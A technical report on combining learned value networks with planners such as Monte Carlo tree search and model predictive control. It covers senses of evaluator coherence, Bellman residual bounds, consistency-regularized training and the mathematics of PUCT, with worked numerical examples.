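# Search and Planning on Top of Inconsistent Learned Evaluators

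## Evaluators, planners and what coherence means

Many AI systems that make decisions combine a learned evaluator with a planner. The learned evaluator is a neural network that estimates how good a situation is, such as the strength of a chess position or the reward a robot can expect from its current state. The planner is an explicit algorithm that looks ahead through possible actions and uses these estimates to choose one. This report calls the two together the combined system.

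The planner follows a fixed rule, but the evaluator's scores are learned. Training pushes the scores towards the data without guaranteeing that they are consistent with each other, so a network can rate a position highly and every position reachable from it poorly. People use "coherence" for several kinds of consistency, and how much of the inconsistency the planner removes depends on which kind one means.

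### States, rewards and values

A state describes the situation at one moment, an action is something the system can do there, and a reward is a number that rates the immediate result. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the example of a machine with ten states of repair, from 10 (excellent) down to 1 (unable to function). Each use may drop the machine to a lower state, with known probabilities, and a repair resets it to 10. If there is a reward for each day's output and a charge for each repair, the owner has a sequential decision problem, because a repair costs money today and its benefits come later. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "repair at 4 or below". Hardt and Recht stress that engineers design the rewards, partly to get the outcome they want and partly to keep the problem solvable.

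A value function V maps each state to the total future reward expected from it, and V* is the value function under optimal play. Most formulations multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that one way to justify this is to assume that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards.

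Optimal values have a useful property. If the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles runs through San Francisco, then its second half is also the best route from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Hardt and Recht use this analogy for the principle of optimality, and the Bellman equation turns the principle into algebra:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(s,a) + \gamma\, V^*(s') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the state that follows s after action a, and 𝔼 is the average over chance outcomes. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest.

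The Bellman backup, written T, applies the right-hand side to any value function, correct or not. It computes the best sum using the current values of the successor states and makes that the new value of s. Repeating this over all states converges to V* in many settings, and is trivial for a machine with ten states. Chess has too many states for any computer to list, so people train a network to estimate V* and then search only a small region around the current position.

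### Three kinds of combined system

The best-known example of tree search over a value network is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move (the prior policy) and an estimate of the outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network learned to produce both by playing games against itself. The fixed parts are the rules of the game, which score finished positions, and Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that simulates many lines of play from the current position and spends most of them on promising moves. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat, so it relied heavily on each of the network's evaluations. The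 learned and fixed parts are less separate in training than in play, because training moves the network's probabilities towards those the search produced, which builds the planner's output into the evaluator.

Model predictive control, a standard method in control engineering, optimizes a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, carries out only the first action, observes the new state, and plans again from there over the same number of steps. On its own, this procedure ignores everything beyond the last planned step. *TD-MPC2* (2023) presents a system that adds a learned terminal value, which scores the state at that last step as an estimate of all later reward. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), which takes TD-MPC2 as its baseline, lists five learned components: an encoder that compresses observations into an internal state, a model of how that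 state changes, a reward model, the terminal value, and a policy that proposes actions. Only the trajectory optimizer and the replanning schedule are fixed. The planner therefore relies on a network to predict future states, whereas AlphaZero's planner uses the true rules of chess.

With language models, the learned component comes before the planner. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) defines a classical planning problem as a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the result of each action. In its example, a truck must deliver packages from warehouses to destinations by loading, moving and unloading. Planners read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits them into a domain file (what the actions require and what they change) and a problem file (the objects, starting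 facts and goal). A language model acting as a formalizer translates a request in ordinary language into one or both files, and a classical planner then finds the plan.

In this third arrangement, the language model is an "evaluator" only in a loose sense, since it mostly writes down what counts as success instead of scoring anything. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) warns that a generated problem can be well formed and solvable but misstate the starting facts or the goal, and the planner will then return a valid plan for the wrong task. The paper's pipeline does include an evaluator in the ordinary sense, a separately prompted language model that compares the PDDL with the request and accepts or rejects it.

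### Four senses of coherence

In the simplest sense, an evaluator is coherent if it gives equivalent inputs equal scores. For example, rotating a chess position with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning, so an evaluator should score both versions the same. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this idea to inputs whose correct answers must stand in some known relation, and checks whether the model's answers do too. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, for instance, should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The tester doesn't need to know any of the correct answers, but a violation shows only that at least one answer is wrong, not which one.

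A fixed algorithm can address this kind of inconsistency directly. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the game of Go, randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it, so that the search averaged over the network's different biases. Silver and colleagues left this step out of AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack the symmetries it requires.

In a second sense, coherence means that a ranking has no cycles. A passenger who prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, an aisle seat to a middle seat, and a middle seat to a window seat has a cyclic ranking. If the passenger pays a small fee for each improvement, three swaps lead back to the original seat with less money. A network that assigns one number to each option passes this test almost automatically, because ranking options by a single number cannot produce a cycle. Cycles can arise if, for example, the system compares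 options two at a time or an option's score depends on something besides the option. One such factor is the search budget, the number of positions the planner may examine before it acts. A system that ranks A above B on a small budget and B above A on a large one shows a preference reversal, even if its ranking at each budget has no cycles.

Lattimore and Hutter call an agent time-consistent if the action it now plans for a future situation is the one it will choose when it gets there. Many people are not time-consistent. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have the $100 immediately than wait another day for the $110. They have learned nothing new about the money, and their preference changes only because they now judge the options from a later time. A planner that moves its window forward makes the same shift in time at every step.

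The last sense is Bellman consistency, which means that the evaluator's values satisfy the Bellman equation at every state. Two of the checks that Fluri and colleagues ran on chess engines test this, although they present them alongside the board rotations. When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it, since the maximum in the equation is then over a single option. The evaluation should also stay roughly the same after the engine's own recommended move. Fluri and colleagues allow for small differences because some uncertainty resolves as a game goes on. Bellman consistency also connects the other senses. If backing up the values doesn't change them, then looking one step ahead gives the same values as looking ten steps ahead, and the choices cannot depend on depth. Where the equation doesn't hold, the size of the error, known as the Bellman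 residual, limits how much the values can differ between depths.

An evaluator can be coherent in all these ways and still be inaccurate. A network that scores every chess position as a draw is useless, yet it treats equivalent boards equally and has no cycles in its ranking. It even satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere short of the final positions, since chess gives no reward before the game ends. Its error shows up at the end of the game, where its score can differ from the result under the rules. If an evaluator satisfied the equation everywhere and also matched the rules at every final position, all its values in a finite game would be exactly right, because each value follows from the ones after it, back to the opening. Bellman consistency is therefore a weak requirement unless something outside the network fixes the final values.

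### What the utility is over

An expected-utility maximizer assigns a number, its utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability under a given action, and takes the action with the highest total. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field's aim in the same way, as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. According to a family of "coherence arguments", anyone whose choices do not fit this description will lose out by their own standards, as the seat-swapping passenger does. These arguments do not by themselves show that a coherent system must be pursuing some recognizable goal.

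That step fails without a further premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, drawing on the researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives one point for each step at which the agent takes the action that policy would take after the history so far, and zero otherwise. The policy earns a point at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximizes expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes Shah's wider conclusion but makes the same observation, using the example of a creature that only twitches.

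A claim of coherence therefore has no content until someone says what the utility is over. The passenger is incoherent if it covers only the final seat and the money left, but may be coherent if it covers whole histories, since the passenger may enjoy changing seats. Any machine's preference reversals can be explained away similarly. If the search budget counts as part of the history, "A after a short search" and "A after a long search" are different outcomes, so there is no reversal. Narrower claims are more useful, and they are worth testing because behaviour can violate them. The natural candidate for AlphaZero is utility over the results of games, and for a predictive controller it is discounted reward. For a classical planner it is whether the goal conditions hold in the final state, sometimes with a cost for the plan added.

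### A small tree with an inconsistent evaluator

Suppose a single decision-maker faces a tree of choices with no discounting and no rewards until the end, and a network scores each state by its estimated chance of success. The network scores state S at 0.6. From S, one action leads to state A, scored at 0.4, and the only other action leads to state B, scored at 0.3.

These numbers cannot all be right. Every route out of S passes through A or B, so S is worth exactly as much as the better of the two. The Bellman backup at S is max(0.4, 0.3) = 0.4, and the residual is 0.2. The score for S may be too high, or the score for A or B may be too low, but we can't tell which from these numbers alone.

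One step of lookahead replaces the 0.6 for S with 0.4, the score of its successor A. The planner's value for S now agrees with its successors' scores, but only because the planner copied it from A. The network has not changed and will return 0.6 the next time it evaluates S. The new value is also not necessarily better. If the true chance of success from A is 0.6, the network was right about S and lookahead has replaced a good estimate with a worse one. Lookahead usually relies on the assumption that states nearer the end are easier to judge, which is reasonable but sometimes false.

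The damage shows when S is itself an option. Let an earlier state R offer a choice between S and another state, W, and let the network score W and everything after it at a steady 0.5. Suppose too that the best-scored state two steps beyond S, reached through A, gets 0.7. The planner scores the states at its search limit with the network and backs those scores up to R:

| Steps searched from R | Value of S | Value of W | Choice at R |
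|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | S |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | W |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | S |

The options at R never change, and within each row the ranking is orderly and the arithmetic is correct, yet the choice reverses twice. If the game had an opponent, the planner would take the minimum at the opponent's turns, and the same thing could happen. A search that reached the end of every line would stop the reversals, because the values would come from the rules instead of the network, but no search gets that far from most chess positions. The reversals would also stop if the evaluator had a residual of zero at S and at every state below it, because all three rows would then show 0.6 for S and the same choice.

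## Bellman consistency as a measure of an evaluator's coherence

In the small tree, the choice at R reversed because the network's scores at and below S had non-zero Bellman residuals. Computing a residual doesn't require knowing any state's true value, so it is a natural measure of an evaluator's coherence. It is a good guide to whether choices depend on search depth, but not to whether the evaluator is right.

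### A value function as a cache

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for this kind of check in 2024, starting with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The program runs faster if it stores its results in a table, called a cache, instead of recomputing them. If a fault changes the sixth entry from 8 to 11, checking only that entry and the two before it reveals the error, because 3 and 5 don't add up to 11. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every local check of this kind passes.

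A value function is a cache too, since it stores the best result obtainable from each state. In Wentworth's example, a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it with a few fixed operations. Only the final number earns points, so the value stored for 23 at time 5 must equal the highest value stored at time 6 for any number that 23 can become in one turn. If every such check passes and the values stored for the end of the game match the points, every stored value is correct, and a player who always moves to the highest-valued number available gets the best possible score.

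The points directly set only the final entries in this table. A different scoring rule would change the stored numbers, but each earlier entry would still have to equal the best of its successors. An observer can therefore run the checks on a system without knowing its goal. Wentworth concludes that a system whose values fail these checks does not maximize any utility over final states. This is slightly too strong as a claim about behaviour, because adding 5 to every entry for time 3, and to no others, makes the checks on either side of time 3 fail without changing the player's moves.

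Wentworth also applies the test to choices alone, by asking whether any coherent values could produce them. Suppose that at the same time step a policy picks a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. If the policy would randomize between equally good options, each of these definite choices shows a strict preference, and no values fit because the cookie would have to be worth more than itself. If the policy may break ties in any way, values fit only if all three foods are worth the same. With enough cycles like this one, every outcome has the same value, so any choice trivially maximizes it.

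All of this depends on there being no rewards along the way. If we may choose those freely, any value function at all passes the test, because we can define the reward at each state as whatever makes the equation true:

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

In the small tree, a reward of 0.2 for passing through S would reconcile its score of 0.6 with its best successor's 0.4. Wentworth accepts this limit and concludes that coherence is a substantive requirement only for long-range goals. For an evaluator, the limit means that a residual counts as an error only relative to rewards fixed in advance. The rules of chess fix those rewards for AlphaZero, but a controller such as TD-MPC2 learns its reward model, so the standard for judging its residuals is partly a network's output.

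### Why a small residual keeps choices stable

Applying the Bellman backup d times to V gives TᵈV, the value a planner with an exact model computes when it looks d steps ahead and scores the last states with V. We write δ for the largest absolute residual over all states.

By definition, the first backup changes no value by more than δ. Now compare the second backup with the first. The successor values going into them differ by at most δ, so their averages over chance outcomes also differ by at most δ. Discounting shrinks the difference to γδ, and picking the best action cannot enlarge it. The same argument applies at every further step, which gives the result that links the different parts of this subject:

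$$\left|T^{d+1}V(s) - T^{d}V(s)\right| \le \gamma^{d}\,\delta$$

If δ is zero, all these values are equal and search depth cannot affect the choice. Replanning makes no difference either, because the action the original plan assigns to a future state is the best one according to V, and when the system reaches that state and plans again, it compares the same options using the same V.

This needs an exact model and a fixed rule for breaking ties. The rule matters because ties are common in games without discounting, where a win now and a win later have the same value. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes AlphaZero playing Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero sometimes passed over a move that would have won immediately, because every available move scored above 0.99. An evaluator with no residual would have exact ties here,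 so the tie-breaking rule would determine how long the game lasted.

When δ isn't zero, we can still identify choices that deeper search won't change. Going from d steps to d + 1 changes the estimated value of each action by at most γᵈδ, so it cannot overturn a lead larger than 2γᵈδ. Searching to any greater depth cannot overturn a lead larger than 2γᵈδ/(1 − γ). Each added step changes the estimates only through the residuals at the edge of the search. In the small tree, the value of S fell by 0.2, the residual at S, when the search went from one step to two. It then rose by 0.3, the residual at A. S initially led W by only 0.1.

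Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, turn the same idea into a practical measurement. They use an agent's learned model and value function to compute V, TV, T²V and so on for its current policy, and treat the spread as a sign that the agent doesn't know the state well. In a one-dimensional example, the spread was zero at the states used for training and clearly above zero elsewhere. The method's main advantage is that it needs no second network. But because the model is also learned, a wide spread may come from a bad model even when the value function is good. A narrow spread doesn't prove that either is accurate, because they can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

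Board games usually have no discounting. With γ = 1, the factor γᵈ is 1 at every depth, so each further step can move a value by the full δ, and d steps can move it by dδ. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, a largest residual of 0.05 would allow a value to drift across the entire scale in 40 steps. Adding an opponent doesn't reduce this drift, since taking a minimum passes errors on just as taking a maximum does. But games end, and values can't drift any further once the search has reached the final positions.

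### From residuals to bad decisions

The residual bounds the error in the values as well as the disagreement between depths. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that when V estimates the value of a fixed policy, its largest error lies between δ/(1 + γ) and δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest residual. The same argument works for V* and the backup used here. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the largest error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

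Next comes the step from wrong values to bad actions. Let ε be the largest difference between V and V*, and let the system always take the action that looks best after one step of lookahead, which makes its policy "greedy". The chosen action may look better than it is by up to γε, and the truly best action may look worse than it is by up to γε. The system can therefore give up at most 2γε with each choice. It makes another choice at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses gives

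$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{greedy}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With d steps of lookahead, the network's errors are discounted d times before they affect the comparison, so the bound becomes 2γᵈε/(1 − γ). This assumes that the planner searches all d steps exhaustively with an exact model.

A task that pays 1 for success and nothing otherwise shows how loose this is, since all its true values lie between 0 and 1. Let γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05. A network with that ε would be very accurate.

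| Steps of lookahead | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 9.04 |
| 100 | 3.66 |
| 230 | 0.99 |
| 528 | 0.05 |

No system can lose more than 1 in this task, so the bound is uninformative until the planner looks about 230 steps ahead. The bound falls to the size of the network's own error, 0.05, at 528 steps. It is so loose because it covers the case where the network overrates the chosen action and underrates the best one, by the full 0.05 each, at every step. A network that overrated every state by exactly 0.05 would have the same ε and lose nothing, because it would still rank the actions correctly.

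The residual also bounds the loss directly, without going through the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues trace bounds of this type to Williams and Baird in 1993 and to Singh and Yee in 1994. TV is within γδ/(1 − γ) of both the optimal value and the greedy policy's true value, so the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). This is the earlier formula with δ in place of ε. Chaining the two earlier bounds would have given a number 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. The direct bound is tighter because an error shared by all states adds a lot to ε and very little to δ, and it has no effect on choices. For judging decisions, the residual is therefore a better quantity than its loose connection to value error suggests, provided that it is the largest residual over all states, which nobody can compute for chess.

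### Evaluators that are consistent and wrong

The network that scores every chess position as a draw is consistent within the game, but it is obviously wrong. The error is harder to notice in an evaluator that gives the exact value of every position in a variant where stalemate is a win for the side that delivers it. A search that uses this evaluator and stops before reaching the stalemates will return the same wrong moves at every depth.

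Fujimoto and colleagues raise a more practical worry about the average residual over a set of data, which is what researchers usually measure. They show that errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If every value is too high by 1, both sides are too high, and with γ = 0.99 the residual is only 0.01. If each value is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the evaluator is equally inaccurate, but its average residual is about 1, a hundred times larger.

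Missing data causes a worse problem. Suppose there are two states and no rewards anywhere, so all true values are zero, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If a network gives the first state the value 100 and the second the value 100/γ, the residual on the data is exactly zero. Replacing 100 with a larger number increases the error without changing the residual, because the data don't constrain the second state's value.

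Fujimoto and colleagues found both effects in simulated robot tasks, using two training methods to estimate the value of an expert policy. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the values on both sides of the equation to close the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the successor's value fixed and moves only the current state's value towards it. On the Humanoid task, with data from a version of the expert that often acted at random, residual minimization had a mean squared residual of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of about 484, but its values were off by only 10%.

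This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the residual to pick the more accurate of two networks. The residual is still correct as a measure of coherence, since the more accurate evaluator was in fact less self-consistent, at least on the data tested. The paper reports a strong correlation between residual and error when the data come from the policy under evaluation and the comparison stays within one training method. A falling residual can therefore indicate falling error during a single training run, even though the residual can't rank the accuracy of networks trained by different methods.

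The gap in the data matters more for search, because a planner examines many states that good play would never reach. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example from tic-tac-toe, which has few enough positions to compare AlphaZero's value for every legal position with the true value. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. An average over the positions that occur in its games would mostly miss these errors.

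### Measuring the coherence of policies

Some systems have no value function to inspect, only behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) works out which policies fail Wentworth's test in a deterministic world where only the final state has value. A failure requires two states at the same time step that can both reach the same two successors. If the policy goes to the first successor from one state and to the second from the other, any values it maximizes must rate the two successors equally. A policy is fully incoherent when such equalities, chained together, cover every final state, as when a policy always stays put in a world where it could have gone anywhere. The post adds that if the policy is only nearly optimal, the two successors must be nearly equal in value.

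Every policy passes the test in a tree, where each state has only one predecessor. The policy never chooses between the same successors twice, so one can always find final values that make its behaviour optimal. Chess is not a tree in this sense, because different positions can lead to the same one. For example, two positions that differ only in whether the white king stands on e1 or e2 may both allow it to move to d1 or d2. But chess has just three results, so if a program chooses d1 in one case and d2 in the other, one can usually conclude only that both moves lead to the same result. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its current state, and according to the post, uncertainty about the state "completely destroys the proof".

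Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, measure coherence by degree instead of using the yes-or-no test. They compare two ways of producing a policy, which are to draw a random action for each state, or to draw a random reward function and pick a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's coherence is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does. Both probabilities are hard to compute, so the researchers generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, they estimate the policy's coherence as p/(1 − p).

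In small random environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that often stayed put were less likely to have come from a reward function, while those that kept more options open were more likely to. When Xu and colleagues made the environments less structured, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifier had much less signal to use. The measure therefore depends heavily on the environment, as the tree case suggests it would. In the comments on the post, Wentworth suggested the simpler check of how well a value function satisfies the Bellman equation with no immediate reward.

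A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), switched to Taxi, a standard environment in which an agent picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. This time the classifier had to distinguish policies trained on rewards only at final states from policies trained on random rewards everywhere. The researchers then tested it on three new groups: policies trained on the normal Taxi task, policies that used Monte Carlo tree search on top of learned values, and trained policies with 70 to 80 actions changed to trap the taxi in loops. They report that the scores matched their intuitions about which groups were coherent.

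That is encouraging, but intuition was the only standard available. The scores then fell for agents trained for more than about 10,000 episodes on the normal task, probably because the classifier was trained only on policies with 1,000 episodes of training. Nothing suggests that these agents had become less coherent. The method also fails in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Anthropic has taken another approach for frontier models, examining whether their failures look like systematic pursuit of a wrong goal or like unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour. The results would not be comparable with a Bellman residual.

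### Training an evaluator to agree with itself

If inconsistency causes trouble for a planner, one response is to penalize it during training. Much of reinforcement learning already does something close to this by moving each value towards the reward plus the next value. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to sequences of actions. Its algorithm trains the values and the policy together to reduce a consistency error over several steps, in a version of the problem that also rewards some randomness in the policy.

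AlphaZero's value network learns from the final results of games instead, so its training doesn't directly require the values of neighbouring positions to agree. *Efficient Learning for AlphaZero via Path Consistency* (Zhao, Tu and Xu, 2022) adds this requirement. In a board game with no rewards before the end, every position along a line of best play has the same true value, a fact that the recommended-move test on chess engines also relies on. The paper's system, PCZero, therefore penalizes the network when its value for a position differs from the average value of nearby positions, which come from the moves played and the lines the search explored.

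Zhao and colleagues report that, after 900,000 games of self-play, PCZero won 94.1% of its 13 × 13 Hex games against the 2015 computer champion, compared with 84.3% for AlphaZero. PCZero fitted the results of its training games less closely than AlphaZero but predicted the results of new games better, which suggests that the consistency penalty stops the network from memorizing individual results. Giving more weight to AlphaZero's ordinary value loss did not have the same effect. AlphaZero's inconsistency on test positions also fell during training, even though it had no such penalty. Correct values are consistent, so some of the consistency comes from accuracy alone.

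The penalty can also do harm if it is applied to the wrong positions. Values should be equal only along a line of best play, but self-play games include exploratory moves and mistakes. Forcing the values before and after a blunder to agree would teach the network that the blunder didn't matter. Zhao, Tu and Xu (2023), in *Generalized Weighted Path Consistency for Mastering Atari Games*, deal with this by giving less weight to states further along the path. They also extend the method to games with intermediate rewards by requiring the sum of the reward collected so far and the estimated future reward to stay constant. On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of experience in each, the new system averaged 198% of human performance. EfficientZero, the system they built on, had reached 194% with four times as much computation, and reached 121% when limited to the same computation as the new system.

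The 2023 paper also contains a theorem that tree search guided by a path-consistent network will find the optimal solution if it runs long enough. Path consistency alone is not sufficient for good play, because a network that calls every chess position a draw is perfectly path-consistent, so the proof adds an assumption. It assumes that states off the optimal path have scores drawn independently from one distribution, with a lower average than the score on the optimal path. Such an evaluator already scores good states above bad ones on average, and the search only has to average out the noise. The theorem therefore applies to search with a good but noisy evaluator, and the independence assumption rules out the shared errors that make real networks hard to correct.

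When the planner's model is also learned, training can adjust both the model and the values to agree with each other. The 2023 paper describes an earlier system, SCZero, that updates both at once to reduce the one-step error, and reports that this improves both the value estimates and the models. Older methods adjusted only the values to fit the model. Updating both gives the system more ways to make them agree, including changing a correct model to fit a wrong value, so it still needs real experience to keep both accurate.

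Work from 2026 puts more emphasis on tying value estimates to actual outcomes. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents QZero, a Go program that uses Q-learning, which trains each action's value on the values of later actions. QZero first goes through what the paper calls an ignition stage, in which it learns from the results of complete games. Its estimates therefore already contain some information about who wins when it starts learning from them. The paper claims strength comparable to AlphaGo, the 2016 program.

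*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero directly with exact solutions to Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Standard AlphaZero remained far from the exact solution in both games. A version with an additional training signal matched the solution perfectly over full games of Chomp on a 10 × 11 board and came close on a 9 × 10 board. It also improved on Connect Four but still made many errors. A low residual could not have revealed these results, because it only measures whether the program's evaluations are consistent with each other.

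Outside games, there may be no final position with a known value. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) considers language models that improve without outside feedback, and argues that several existing methods, including debate between models, search for the most coherent set of behaviours across many contexts. Its algorithm repeatedly picks one context and draws a new response there, conditioned on the current responses in all the others. In place of known final values, the method relies on the pretrained model as a prior, which the paper argues is the best one available. The improved model therefore keeps any error that the pretrained model makes consistently across contexts, because such an error does not reduce coherence.

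## How Monte Carlo tree search turns network outputs into a move

The bounds in the last section assume a planner that follows every line to a fixed depth and backs up the best value. AlphaZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a limited number of positions, spread unevenly over the available moves, and backs up averages. The search also relies on the network's other output, the prior policy, which doesn't appear in the Bellman equation. The prior matters more for coherence than the averaging does.

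### One simulation

The search builds a tree of positions with the current one at its root. For each move a from a position s in the tree, it stores a visit count n(s,a), an average value Q(s,a), and the prior probability P(s,a) that the network gave the move. A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, taking at each position the move with the highest score under this rule:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

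Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. Researchers call the rule PUCT, for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus falls when the search visits it and slowly rises when the search visits other moves, so the search eventually returns to any move with a nonzero prior.

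When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it once. The network returns a value for the position and a prior for each legal move. Each of these moves starts with no visits and an average of 0. If the game is over, AlphaZero uses the result under the rules instead of the network's value. The search then includes the value in the running average of every move on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

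After N simulations, AlphaZero in match play chooses the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because a move with a single visit can have a high average by luck.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor that runs almost the same search inside a learned model of the game. Its c grows with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so treating c as a constant is a close approximation.

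### Six simulations by hand

In the small tree from the first section, the choice at state R is between S and W. The network scores S at 0.6, its successors A and B at 0.4 and 0.3, and W and every state after it at 0.5. It scores the best state beyond A, which we'll call D, at 0.7.

For the search, let A lead only to D, and let everything after D also score 0.7. The prior at R is 0.6 for S and 0.4 for W, the prior at S is even, and c is 1. Ties go to the move with the higher prior, or to A if the priors are equal. There is no opponent, so values don't change sign.

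| Simulation | PUCT score of S | PUCT score of W | Path from R | New network score | Average for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | S | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | S, A | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.57 | S, A, D | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.69 | S, A, D, next state | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | S, B | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.89 | W | 0.5 | 0.54 |

S finishes with five visits and W with one, so the search plays S. Fixed-depth lookahead gave S the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 in turn, so its choice reversed twice. The tree search's average for S stays between 0.50 and 0.60, never below W's steady 0.5.

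We can write the value of S after n visits as

$$\frac{1}{n}\,V(S) + \sum_a \frac{n(S,a)}{n}\,Q(S,a)$$

where V(S) is the network's own score for S. After five visits, this is one fifth of 0.6, three fifths of A's average of 0.6, and one fifth of B's 0.3, which adds up to 0.54. It resembles a Bellman backup with two changes. The state's original score keeps a share of 1/n, and an average weighted by visits replaces the maximum.

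The conflict between S's score and its successors' scores therefore fades quickly, since the original 0.6 will count for only one hundredth of the average after 100 visits. The conflict between A and D fades in the same way. However, including B's 0.3 pulls the average below S's true value even if the evaluator is flawless, because a player who reaches S would go to A. This effect shrinks only as visits concentrate on A.

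Averaging can't remove an error that many positions share. If the network overrates D and everything after it by 0.3, more visits only bring the average closer to a value that is 0.3 too high. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps AlphaZero because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas the search in conventional chess engines carries the largest errors up to the root. This is plausible, but how much the errors cancel depends on how independent they are. If the scores of 100 positions each have a typical error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.02. If a quarter of the variance is common to all 100, the typical error of the average is about 0.10, and adding more positions would not bring it below that.

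Averaging doesn't correct the prior either. Suppose we swap the priors at R, so that S gets 0.4 and W gets 0.6, and leave every value as it was. The search now visits W four times and then S twice. Both averages end at exactly 0.5, and the search plays W because it has more visits. This reversal comes entirely from the prior.

### What the visit counts maximize

The designers of PUCT put it together by hand, loosely following the theory of slot-machine problems, in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls among machines with unknown payouts. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the visit counts nevertheless approximate the solution of a definite optimization problem. Let y(a) be the share of visits that goes to move a at some position. The shares approximate the y that maximizes

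$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of choosing a move according to y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y approaches zero on any move that the prior allows. With K moves available, the weight on this penalty is

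$$\lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{K+N}$$

The solution has a simple form:

$$y(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with α set so that the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out that this is essentially the policy that gives every move the same PUCT score. The connection makes sense, because the search always visits the move with the highest score, and a visit usually lowers it, so the scores tend to level out.

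Grill and colleagues show that, at each step, PUCT picks the move for which an extra visit would increase the objective fastest. It also never picks a move whose current share of visits exceeds its share in the solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, any move's share of visits differs from its share in the solution by at most (K − 1)/(K + N). K appears in this formula because the analysis adds one extra visit to every move's count.

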